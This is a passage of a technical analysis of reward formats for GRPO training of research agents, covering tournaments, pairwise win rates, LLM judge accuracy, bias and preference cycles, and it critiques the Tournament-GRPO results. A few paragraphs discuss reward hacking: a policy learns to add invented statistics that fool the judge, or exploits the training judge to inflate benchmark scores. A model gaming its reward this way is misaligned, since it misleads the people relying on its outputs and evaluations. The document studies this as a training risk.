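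TourRank concentrates on the top of the ranking, which makes sense for search because users rarely read past the first results. But GRPO uses all eight answers, and a single knockout tournament gives the bottom four the same advantage of −0.83, even if one of them is nearly as good as the winner.

The even spacing of the win-rate advantages also has a drawback, because it discards the size of the differences between answers. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with a scale based purely on rank, from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst in equal steps. For eight answers, these are the win-rate advantages multiplied by 1.31, so win rates from a consistent judge give the same information as a ranking.

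Choi and colleagues see this as an improvement, because reward models trained on comparisons are better at ordering answers than at measuring the gaps between them. But that depends on whether the measured gaps are real. Suppose seven reports are equally good and the eighth is far worse. Accurate scores would give the worst report an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. A judge that ranks all eight consistently would give the worst report −1.53 and spread the seven equal reports from −1.09 to +1.53, so the policy would learn from differences that don't exist.

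### A judge that makes mistakes

Now suppose the judge picks the better answer in 80 percent of two-way matches, and its errors are independent. The best answer has to win three matches in a row, so it wins a knockout with a probability of 0.8³, or 51.2 percent. The same assumption gives every answer's chance of winning, its expected points and its expected win rate:

| True rank | Wins the knockout | Expected points | Expected win rate |
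|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 22.9% | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2.2% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The best answer loses more than a third of its expected points, and the second-best loses almost none. After many repeats, the best answer's share of the positive advantage would fall from 76 to 60 percent. The win rates move closer together but stay evenly spaced, so the expected pattern of advantages is unchanged after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

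The larger problem with a single knockout is the variation around these averages. The best answer loses its opening match 20 percent of the time, and the policy then moves away from it. Its win rate falls below the group average of 0.5 only if it loses at least four of its seven comparisons, which happens 3.3 percent of the time. Adding tournaments narrows the difference. The best answer's total falls below the group average 10 percent of the time with two tournaments, 6 percent with three and 5 percent with four, but four tournaments require as many judge decisions as the win rates do.

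Assuming a constant accuracy of 80 percent probably makes the tournament look better than it is. The winners of early matches tend to be good answers, so the later matches, which produce the tournament's extra weight at the top, tend to be closer and harder to judge. If a judge is right in 90 percent of opening matches, 80 percent of second-round matches and 60 percent of finals, its average accuracy over the seven matches is 83 percent, but the best answer wins only 43 percent of tournaments.

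### What repeats can and cannot fix

These calculations assume that every match brings a new, independent error, which isn't true of Yang and colleagues' judge. They set its temperature to 0, which switches off random sampling, so the same prompt should return the same choice. A repeat changes the pairings and the order in which the judge sees the answers, but if two answers meet again in the same order, the prompt is the same and the match adds no new information.

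Eight answers form 28 pairs, and each pair can appear in two orders, so matches of two have only 56 possible prompts. Eight knockouts use 56 judge calls, and some will be duplicates. Matches of four have far more possible prompts (1,680), because there are 70 possible sets of four answers and 24 orders for each set.

Temperature 0 doesn't always remove all randomness. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) called their judges twice on every prompt at that setting because responses from the commercial service could still vary. But this variation is small and does little to make the judges' errors independent.

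With more repeats, the random draw affects the totals less, and they approach the expected points under the judge's own preferences, including its mistakes. Repeats also reduce the effect of display order. If the judge picks whichever of two answers it reads first, each answer wins about half of their meetings, and the two end up with similar totals.

They don't correct an error that the judge makes in both orders. Suppose the judge always prefers the second-best answer to the best but gets every other pair right. The second-best answer then wins every knockout, and the two answers swap advantages, so the second-best gets +2.32 and the best gets +0.61. They also swap under win rates, but the values are +1.53 and +1.09. The error therefore shifts these two advantages about four times as much in the tournament as under win rates.

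Display order can also bias the win rate. Yang and colleagues used 28 calls for the 28 pairs, so the judge saw each pair in only one order. If a program always puts the lower-numbered rollout first and the judge favors the first answer, rollout 1 benefits in all seven of its comparisons and rollout 8 in none. Randomizing the order of each pair would spread the benefit across rollouts. Judging both orders would mostly cancel it, but would double the number of calls. Xu and colleagues found that, for the stronger judges they tested, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders worked better than picking one order at random.

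### Preference cycles

A judge can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the judge is right with probability $p$ on every pair, independently, the chance of such a cycle among three answers is $p(1-p)$. This is 16 percent for the judge in the example above and 25 percent for a judge that guesses at random.

Xu and colleagues measured how often a judge's preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, using answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0 percent of the instructions when the models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5 percent when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21 to 23 percent in every case, close to the rate expected from random choices. Position bias caused some of the cycles, but not all.

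Newer judges also produce cycles. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models compare every pair in groups of four answers. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle in 5.0 percent of the groups and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2 percent. If errors were independent, a judge with 80 percent accuracy on every pair would produce a cycle in 43 percent of such groups, and an error rate of 2 to 3 percent would explain the observed rates.

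A low cycle rate shows that the judges are consistent, but they may still be less than 97 percent accurate. A judge that consistently prefers longer answers ranks them by length and produces no cycles. A judge can also misorder two answers that are adjacent in the true ranking, often without creating a cycle. A consistent judge may repeat these errors in every tournament.

Cycles affect the two formats differently. Suppose the three best of eight answers form a cycle and each beat the other five. Each wins six of its seven comparisons, so all three have a win rate of 0.86. A single knockout produces one winner, and the draw decides which of the three it is. Over many repeats with new draws, the three would win about equally often.

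Liu, Zhang and colleagues try to recover a ranking by deleting the fewest comparisons needed to break every cycle. In an example based on theirs, answer 1 beats four others, answer 2 beats 3 and 4, answer 3 beats 4 and 5, answer 4 beats 5, and answer 5 beats 2. The win rates are 1.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Every cycle includes answer 5's surprising win over answer 2. With that comparison deleted, the remaining wins minus losses are 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, and both ties are gone. (In practice they use a fast approximation that doesn't always find the smallest deletion.)

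The repair assumes that cycles come from random errors, which the paper considers typical when the judge assesses a single quality. A research rubric has several. Take three reports with these grades:

| Report | Coverage | Depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Z | 5 | 9 | 7 |

A judge that picks the report with the better grade on most criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, without making an error. With equal weights, per-criterion scoring gives all three reports the same reward, and so does the win rate. Deleting one of the three comparisons would put the reports in an order that the grades don't support. Another approach, used in *Who can we trust?* (2026), is to combine comparisons from several models and estimate how reliable each model is, instead of assuming that a single judge is consistent.

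### The loss of absolute level

Relative rewards don't show whether a group of reports is good. The best of eight unusable reports can still win every comparison and get a reward of 1. GRPO's update ignores the group's overall quality in any format, but developers can use scores to track progress or to drop groups in which every report fails, which they can't do with wins within a group.

Relative rewards also carry little information about how far apart the reports are in quality. Suppose all eight are equally good and the judge picks winners at random. A knockout still awards 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the rescaling still produces a 1 and a 0. Win rates are closer together, with a typical standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks the reports consistently. Dr. GRPO would preserve this difference and make a smaller update, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation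 removes it. The eight win rates can't all tie, because the reports share 28 wins, an average of 3.5 each. Both formats therefore update the policy on every group, even when the reports are equally good.

Rescaling can also hide disagreement. In the sanitation example, Report A received the full tournament reward with three of a possible six points, the same reward it would have received for winning both tournaments.

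For the same reason, the mean reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving. The mean win rate in a group is always exactly 0.5, however good the policy is. The mean of the rescaled points from a single knockout is always 0.29. Repeating the tournament can change the mean, but the change is misleading. The mean is still 0.29 if the same report wins two tournaments and at least one report earns nothing, but it was 0.58 in the sanitation group, where different reports won. A rising curve can therefore mean that the tournaments agree less about which report is best. Adding the format reward also makes the curve rise as the policy learns the layout, even if the reports get no better. Yang and colleagues therefore used the reward curve only to check that the reward system was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

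Comparing every report with a fixed anchor answer would give some indication of the policy's overall quality, since a better policy would beat the anchor more often. But the ranking can depend on the anchor. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline model, the order changed with the baseline. Comparing all the models with each other and fitting a strength score for each one to the results raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0 to 96.4 percent.

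## Accuracy and repeatability of judges on fixed answers

The calculations above assumed a judge that picks the better of two answers 80 percent of the time and makes independent errors. Researchers can test such assumptions without training a policy. They give a judge a fixed set of answers with known rankings and count how often it agrees with those rankings, or they ask it the same question several times and measure how much its verdicts vary. The tests below use chat answers, summaries and mathematics problems, most of them much shorter than a research report.

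### Scores and comparisons from the same judges

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open-weight judges in both formats. The data were 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. For separate scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher rating counted as its choice. For comparison, it read both answers and named the better one. It did this once in each display order, and the accuracy is the average of the two. The experimenters then repeated both tests with a reference answer by GPT-4o in the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

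| Test set | Separate scores | Comparison | Scores with reference | Comparison with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (instructions) | 77.8 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (misleading answers) | 65.0 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 74.9 |
| MTBench (conversations) | 68.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 60.8 | 70.2 | 67.4 | 74.5 |
| HREF (mixed tasks) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
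| **Average** | **67.8** | **72.3** | **73.6** | **79.1** |

Without a reference, comparison is ahead by 4.5 points on average, but ties could explain much of that. A scale from 1 to 5 produces many ties, and the rule that the higher rating wins doesn't cover them. If ties counted as errors, ties on 9 percent of the pairs would account for the whole gap, since a coin toss would get half of them right. In training, a tie does less harm than a wrong choice, because tied reports get the same advantage, while a wrong choice pushes the policy toward the worse report.

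The reference answer made a bigger difference than the format. A judge that scored answers separately with a reference (73.6 percent) did slightly better than one that compared them without a reference (72.3 percent). Adding a reference to the comparison prompt with little guidance gained only 1.7 points. More detailed instructions to check facts against the reference and see how closely each answer matched it added another 5.1. Research questions don't come with reference answers, although a stronger model could write them.

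The choice of judge mattered most. In plain comparisons without a reference, accuracy ranged from 47.0 percent for Mistral-7B, slightly worse than guessing, to 85.2 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen2.5-72B, which judged the *Tournament-GRPO* runs, reached 79.4 percent, so the assumed 80 percent is about right for that model on these tasks, though long reports may be harder to compare.

### Choosing among four answers or sixteen

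Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, compared three judging formats on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a judge picks the best of four answers and guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The judge scored each answer alone, ranked all four in one call, or compared them in pairs. They used 1,313 prompts about general questions, factual accuracy, precise instructions and mathematics.

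The 13 smallest judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, averaged 17.3 percent accuracy with separate scores, 21.0 percent with joint ranking and 19.7 percent with pairwise comparison. All three are worse than guessing because the test counts a tie or a badly formatted reply as an error. For example, a judge that gives each answer an 8, 9 or 10 at random produces a single top answer only 44 percent of the time, so it is right 11 percent of the time. These figures therefore partly measure how often a small model gives a usable verdict. Pairwise comparison was more accurate than separate scoring for seven of the 13 judges and less accurate for the other six.

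Six larger judges gave clearer results:

| Judge | Separate scores | Joint ranking | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4 | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13.8 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 18.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.4 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.1 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.8 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| **Average** | **23.4** | **30.1** | **33.9** |

(The paper's own per-model averages for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 appear to be swapped, so these come from its results for the four subjects.)

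On average, judges did better when comparing answers, but both Qwen3 models did best when scoring each answer separately. Their difficulty with joint ranking varied by subject. Qwen3 14B found the best answer for 53 percent of the general questions but only 4 percent of the mathematics problems. A result so far below the 25 percent expected by chance suggests that it often failed to give a valid ranking. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, which may have cut the model off while it was still working through the four solutions.

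Wang and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles a GRPO group. One model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a judge picked the best, and a benchmark graded the pick. The judges were five small OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. On RewardBench 2, the same judges had averaged 21.4 percent with joint ranking, 15.1 percent with pairwise ranking and 13.6 percent with separate scores. In this test, however, separate scoring picked better answers than either kind of ranking, and the picks from ranking sometimes got worse as the number of answers grew. Joint ranking may have done worse because a prompt with 16 answers is long for a small model, but that would not explain the pairwise results, since a pairwise prompt contains only two answers.

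This result matters for training because RewardBench 2 uses answers from more than 40 models of very different ability, while the rollouts in a GRPO group all come from one policy. A judge that can tell a strong model's answer from a weak model's may rank eight attempts by the same model poorly.

### When a rubric helps

A rubric is supposed to make a judge more accurate, but a bad one can do the opposite. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B with several kinds of rubric, which each judge wrote for itself. One test set was 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers from JudgeBench, a collection of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The other was PPE, with 10,200 pairs on which users of a public chatbot site had voted. Accuracy in percent:

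| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the question alone cost both judges 10 to 16 points. Sample answers repaired most of the damage, but the rubric still beat having no rubric in only one case out of four. Refinement helped in all four. It works as follows:

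1. The model splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy, because such a criterion hardly separates them.
2. It drops duplicates, along with criteria that prefer a weak model's answers to a strong model's.
3. A formula gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts overlap.

On JudgeBench, this raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate that shows when extra criteria help. In the simplest case, $m$ criteria have equal weight, and each favors the better answer by $\mu$ on average, with random error of size $\sigma$. If the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$, then

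$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right).$$

The last fraction acts as the effective number of criteria. If errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples it. If errors have a correlation of 0.3, it rises only from 2.5 to 3.0, so the 13 extra criteria add about as much as half of one independent criterion. The formula also requires $\mu$ to be positive. A criterion that tends to favor the worse answer makes the judge less accurate, even if the judge applies it consistently.

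Much of GPT-4o's gain came from seeing answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote half of the samples. When GPT-4o saw only its own answers, the refined rubric scored 62.3 percent on JudgeBench instead of 73.3, which is still better than no rubric. Gemini's answers probably helped in the same way as the reference answers in Shi and colleagues' tests.

The drop doesn't prove that the criteria misled the judge, because the experiment changed the judging format along with the rubric. Without a rubric, the judge named the better answer directly. With one, it answered yes or no on each criterion for each answer, and the answer with the higher weighted total won. Two answers by the same model can easily tie under this format, which leaves no winner. If a quarter of the pairs had tied and the judge had been right on 57 percent of the rest, it would have scored about 43 percent, roughly what GPT-4o got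 with its worst rubric.

For research agents, the safer practice is to write criteria after reading some reports, as DR Tulu does.

### Real and superficial differences

The same judge often gives different verdicts in different formats. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores a judge gave two answers separately implied the same verdict as its direct comparison of them. For eight existing models, the two verdicts matched in 46 to 61 percent of cases. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B was 54 percent. At most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right, so Qwen2.5-72B's average accuracy over the two formats can't exceed 77 percent on those data. Some of the conflicts may be ties, which separate scores produce more easily.

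Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that superficial features can flip a judge's comparisons more easily than its scores, which is a reason to trust the scores in some of these conflicts.

For example, suppose tidy formatting raises a judge's impression of a report by 0.3 points out of 10, and two reports are equally good apart from their formatting. If the judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, the tidier report scores higher only when the bonus carries it past a rounding boundary, which happens 30 percent of the time. Otherwise the two reports tie. If the judge compares them directly, the tidier one wins every time.

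Comparison also amplifies real differences in quality. If one report is 0.3 points better because it justifies its sample size, rounding hides that difference 70 percent of the time, while comparison always detects it. Comparison therefore helps when close reports differ mainly in substance and hurts when they differ mainly in style. Decimal scores would preserve both kinds of difference, and GRPO could then magnify them when it divides by the standard deviation.

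Shi and colleagues' results fit this account. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse answer in each pair is superficially appealing, for example because it has an engaging tone or better formatting. This is the only one of the five sets on which separate scores were more accurate than plain comparison (65.0 versus 61.7 percent). The pattern is similar for stronger judges. On the other four sets, GPT-4o's comparisons were 5 to 11 points more accurate than separate scoring (averaged over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), but on LLMBar-Adversarial they were only half a point more accurate.

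One remedy is to have the judge list the drawbacks of each answer separately before it compares the answers. This raised the accuracy of the 11 open judges on the adversarial pairs from 61.7 to 71.5 percent, but lowered it by one to two points on three of the other four sets. Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't help on the adversarial pairs (60.1 percent), so the benefit seems to come from examining each answer alone.

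Training on comparisons can also help a judge that later scores answers one at a time. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, started with answers that either met or failed a single criterion. For each one, a language model wrote a second answer with the opposite label but the same style, length and topic. A Qwen3-8B judge trained on both single answers and these pairs averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights both labels equally, compared with 87.9 when trained on single answers alone. The pairs helped because the two answers differed only on the criterion. Reports from a real policy differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate a single criterion.

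### Order, cycles and shared errors

Shi and colleagues averaged accuracy over both display orders, which hides how often a judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, scores 50 percent. When the order decides the verdict on a pair, the judge is right in only one of the two orders, so the share of such pairs can be at most twice its error rate. Qwen2.5-72B has an error rate of 20.6 percent, so its limit is 41 percent. The true share may be far lower, but accuracy alone can't rule out a large order effect.

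Joint ranking also has position bias, which Wang and colleagues describe as severe, and it was the format most sensitive to prompt wording. Across three versions of the prompt, the accuracy of the Llama 3 judges varied by 3.7 points with joint ranking, 1.7 with separate scores and 1.6 with pairs.

Judges' errors may be systematic rather than independent. One sign of this is the low rates of preference cycles in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, described above. Another is how often different judges agree. With the prompt that Shi and colleagues designed for comparisons without a reference, their 11 judges matched the human label 73.7 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, two judges would have chosen the same answer about 61 percent of the time. They did so 76.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than they matched the human label. The judges tend to fail on the same pairs,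 perhaps because those pairs are hard, the human label is wrong, or some feature misleads all of them. Whatever the cause, adding more judges will remove fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent.

### Does joint ranking give steadier rewards?

*Prioritizing the Best* tested repeatability on mathematics problems with images. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, read solutions by a small vision-language model. In one format, it scored each solution separately from 0 to 1. In the other, it ranked all the solutions with a correct final answer in a single call, with ties allowed. A program then converted the ranks into win rates and subtracted their mean. Solutions with a wrong answer got a ranking reward of 0.

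The experimenters assigned rewards four times to the same eight solutions for each of 500 problems, with the judge's temperature at 0.7. The mean variance of a solution's reward across the four runs was 0.026 with separate scoring (a standard deviation of about 0.16) and 0.016 with joint ranking (about 0.13).

The lower variance of joint ranking would mean a better signal only if the rewards of different solutions were equally far apart in both formats. Halving every score would cut the variance over repeats from 0.026 to 0.0065, but GRPO would compute the same advantages. Noise should therefore be measured as the variance over repeats divided by the variance between solutions. Suppose the solutions' average rewards have a variance of 0.10 with separate scoring but only 0.04 with joint ranking, because the judge declares many ties. The ratios are then 0.26 and 0.40, so ranking gives the noisier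 signal. The paper doesn't report the variance between solutions, so it doesn't show that joint ranking gives a less noisy training signal.

The variance comparison also favors ranking because wrong answers always get a ranking reward of 0. The reward is fixed too for a correct solution when there is no other correct solution to rank it against. If ranking's average variance of 0.016 includes these fixed rewards and they make up half of the total, the variance among the solutions the judge ranked is 0.032, which is higher than the 0.026 for separate scoring. The two methods have equal variance when fixed rewards make up 38 percent of the total, assuming that separate scores vary equally for right and wrong solutions.

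The prompts also differed, in that only the ranking prompt included the correct answer to the problem and told the judge to declare a tie unless one answer was clearly better. Either difference could make the verdicts steadier, regardless of the format. ArenaRL's noise test at least compares the variation in repeated scores for one answer with the differences between answers.

### What changes once the policy learns

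A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can understate how much a weakness matters in training, because the test set's mistakes are fixed while the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge rewards. Suppose invented statistics fool a judge, and 1 in 100 test answers contains them. If answers are paired at random, about 2 percent of pairs have invented statistics in only one answer, so this weakness can lower the judge's measured accuracy by at most 2 points. In training, answers with invented statistics win, so the policy writes more of them. When half of its answers contain invented statistics, they can decide half of all comparisons.

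A judge can also lose accuracy simply because the answers become unfamiliar. In *Prioritizing the Best*, a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps helped early in training, but the benefit faded as the policy's solutions changed.

Random errors in a judge's scores push the policy in different directions in different groups and partly cancel over thousands of groups, while a systematic error pushes it the same way every time. Accuracy on fixed answers counts both kinds equally, so it can't show how much a policy would gain from a better judge. Wang and colleagues replaced separate scoring with a method that guesses the question from the answer and checks how well the guess matches the real question. This raised the accuracy of two small judges on RewardBench 2 by 11.5 and 8.2 points, but the policies trained with them improved by only 1.1 and 0.8 points on average across five benchmarks.

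## The four formats compared in training on research tasks

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers doesn't settle which format trains the better agent, so researchers also have to compare the formats in training. In *Tournament-GRPO*, published in May 2026, Yang and colleagues trained the same policy with holistic scores, per-criterion scores, pairwise win rates and tournament points. They report that the best tournament run scored 4.52 points higher than the strongest alternative on a 100-point scale.

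### What the runs had in common

Every run in the main comparison used the set-up described at the start of the report, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and eight rollouts per query, each limited to 18,000 tokens.

About 5,000 of the queries came from DR Tulu. Shao and colleagues had collected them from SearchArena, a set of general questions from real users, and OpenScholar, a scientific counterpart. A language model rated these questions from 1 to 5 so that weak ones could be dropped. Another 4,000 queries came from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset for *Rubrics as Rewards*. All the queries call for long answers. At 16 queries per step, one pass through the 9,000 takes about 560 steps. Yang and colleagues report their main results at steps 600 and 1,100, close to the end of the first and second passes.

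Yang and colleagues kept DR Tulu's queries but replaced its rubrics with the fixed GPT-4o rubrics described earlier. For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues had a language model write criteria from web search results for the queries from SearchArena and OpenScholar. The other 4,000 queries started with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, and both sets gained more criteria during training. Yang and colleagues' choice of rubrics may have held back all their runs. When Shao and colleagues trained for 500 steps with fixed rubrics, rubrics based on a search raised the average over four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7, while rubrics written without a search raised it only to 55.6. On DeepResearch Bench, which Yang and colleagues use, the rubrics written without a search lowered the score from 39.4 to 37.6.

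The judge's prompts differ in one respect besides the format. Both comparison prompts include an instruction to prefer answers that are accurate, complete, well supported and direct. The holistic and per-criterion prompts don't, so the judge had slightly more guidance in the comparison runs. Pairwise comparison and tournaments with two answers per match use the same prompt and differ only in which pairs the judge reads and how the program turns the judge's choices into rewards. The cleanest comparison in the study is therefore between these two formats.

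### How DeepResearch Bench grades a report

DeepResearch Bench contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. People with a doctorate or more than five years of experience in the field proposed them. Du and colleagues grade a report in four steps:

1. A judge decides how much comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability should each count for the task. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights.
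2. The judge writes specific criteria for each of the four dimensions and weights those too.
3. It reads the agent's report next to a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
4. A program computes the weighted totals, $T$ for the agent's report and $R$ for the reference, and combines them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{T}{T+R}.$$

A score of 50 therefore means the report is as good as the reference, and a report with half the reference's points gets 33.3. The reference reports came from Google's research agent, Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, in April 2025.

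With Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, this procedure agreed with human experts on 71.3 percent of pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with each other on 68.4 percent. Without the reference report, the judge's agreement with the experts fell to 66.6 percent. Du and colleagues measured these rates on the 50 Chinese tasks, with reports from four agents, so they are weak evidence of how well a different judge would do.

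Yang and colleagues did use a different judge. They later regraded some of their policies with a model they call "unseen" to rule out overfitting to the training judge, which implies that the training judge had also produced the main scores. Those scores are certainly not on the official scale. The best policy in the main comparison got 55.09 at step 1,100, or about 23 percent more points than the reference. On the official scale, Google's agent scores 48.88, OpenAI's 46.98 and DR Tulu-8B 45.4. It would be surprising if a model of this size wrote better reports than all three, but much less so if it had only learned to score well with the judge used in its training.

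The benchmark also measures much the same qualities as the training rubrics. GPT-4o had to sort its criteria into five categories: coverage, depth, fit with the instructions, communication, and grounding in sources. The first four correspond to the benchmark's four dimensions. DeepResearch Bench separately tests whether citations support their claims, but the scores below don't include that test, so a policy could score higher while citing its sources badly.

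### Scores at the two checkpoints

| Training reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.13 | 32.13 |
| Holistic scores, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Per-criterion scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Pairwise win rate | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament | 52.28 | 55.09 |

Yang and colleagues also trained with Dr. GRPO, once with holistic scores and once with per-criterion scores. They report an average of 38.98 at step 600 across all five runs with absolute scores. The two Dr. GRPO runs must therefore have averaged 36.45, lower than any of the other three.

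The reported lead of 4.52 points is the gap between the best tournament and pairwise win rates at step 1,100. But GDPO was slightly ahead of pairwise at that point, so the lead over the strongest alternative is 4.38. This small difference matters because GDPO, which uses absolute scores on single criteria, had caught up with a format that compares every pair of reports.

The two per-criterion runs differ only in how they normalize the judge's scores, and by step 1,100 GDPO was 9.51 points ahead of GRPO. The best tournament was 13.89 points ahead of per-criterion GRPO. Changing the normalization therefore closed about two-thirds of a gap that might otherwise be attributed to comparing reports. GDPO's advantage may not be reliable, though. At step 600 it was two points behind GRPO, and in *RankBuffer* (2026), which trained a model on chat and writing, GRPO beat GDPO on all four benchmarks.

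The holistic run stands out because it gained more than six points by step 600 and then lost nearly all of them by step 1,100. The policy could have learned to exploit the judge, though this should have kept the score up if the training judge also did the grading. In two further experiments, described below, the holistic runs kept improving between the same two checkpoints, so the drop may be bad luck in one run. If so, the 23-point gap between holistic scores and the best tournament at step 1,100 greatly overstates the effect of the format.

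### One run for each setting

"Best tournament" in the table refers to two different runs: the knockout with two reports per match and three repeats at step 600, and the bracket with four reports per match and eight repeats at step 1,100. The bracket had scored poorly at the first checkpoint. Yang and colleagues picked each run by its score on DeepResearch Bench, the same benchmark used to measure its lead.

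This would matter less if the tournament scores followed a clear pattern. These are the results for matches of two at step 600:

| Tournaments per group | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 |
| 2 | 51.01 |
| 3 | 52.28 |
| 4 | 46.33 |

The policy trained with four repeats of the tournament scored six points lower than the one trained with three. More repeats reduce the effect of chance in the draw, so scores should improve or at least level off. There is no obvious reason for a fourth tournament to make the reward that much worse, and random variation between training runs seems a more likely cause. If that variation can produce a six-point gap, it can also produce the 4.38-point gap between a tournament and GDPO.

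The tournament results in the table also depend on the number of repeats. A single tournament did slightly worse than per-criterion GRPO, while four tournaments (46.33) were level with pairwise win rates (46.25), using the same prompt and the same number of judge calls.

At step 1,100, the effect of running more tournaments per group depended on match size. With one tournament, matches of four scored 53.14 and matches of two scored 50.20. With four tournaments, matches of four scored 50.32 and matches of two scored 55.04. The score for matches of four fell by almost three points between one tournament and four, then rose by almost five between four and eight.

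Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. Early in training, some reports in a group are clearly bad, and a knockout removes them quickly. Later the reports are closer in quality, and a larger match with two winners gives a gentler signal. The two winning settings fit this explanation. But with four tournaments per group, the knockout pulled ahead as training went on, contrary to the explanation. At step 1,600 it still led by 54.46 to 52.16.

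Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the apparent gain. Yang and colleagues tried at least eight tournament settings: matches of two with one, two, three, four and eight repeats, and matches of four with one, four and eight. If all eight were only as good as the baseline, and scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the eight would still beat a single baseline run by 4.3 points on average. Yang and colleagues trained once per setting, so the real standard deviation is unknown, but the drop after the third repeat makes 3 points look plausible.

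Averaging over settings gives a fairer estimate than taking the best one. The five tournament scores above for step 1,100, including the best setting's 55.09, have a mean of 52.76, about two points higher than the scores for GDPO and pairwise win rates. Two of the five tournament runs scored lower than both.

### Regrading with another judge

To check that the policies had not merely learned to please their judge, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, grade the checkpoints from step 600:

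| Training reward | Main evaluation | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| Holistic scores, GRPO | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| Per-criterion scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Pairwise win rate | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| 1 tournament | 42.40 | 38.64 |
| 2 tournaments | 51.01 | 42.02 |
| 3 tournaments | 52.28 | 38.71 |
| 4 tournaments | 46.33 | 43.06 |

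This is the study's best evidence for tournaments. All four tournament runs, including the single tournament that had trailed pairwise win rates in the main evaluation, beat every other run. Counting the two Dr. GRPO runs, which scored 28.13 and 30.02, there are ten trained policies. If the reward made no difference and their order were random, the four tournament runs would take the top four places once in 210 times, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between tournaments and the other rewards as a whole.

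Chance is a better explanation for the gap between tournaments and pairwise win rates, because there is only one pairwise run. If five policies were equally good, that run would come last one time in five. It came fourth of the five in the main evaluation.

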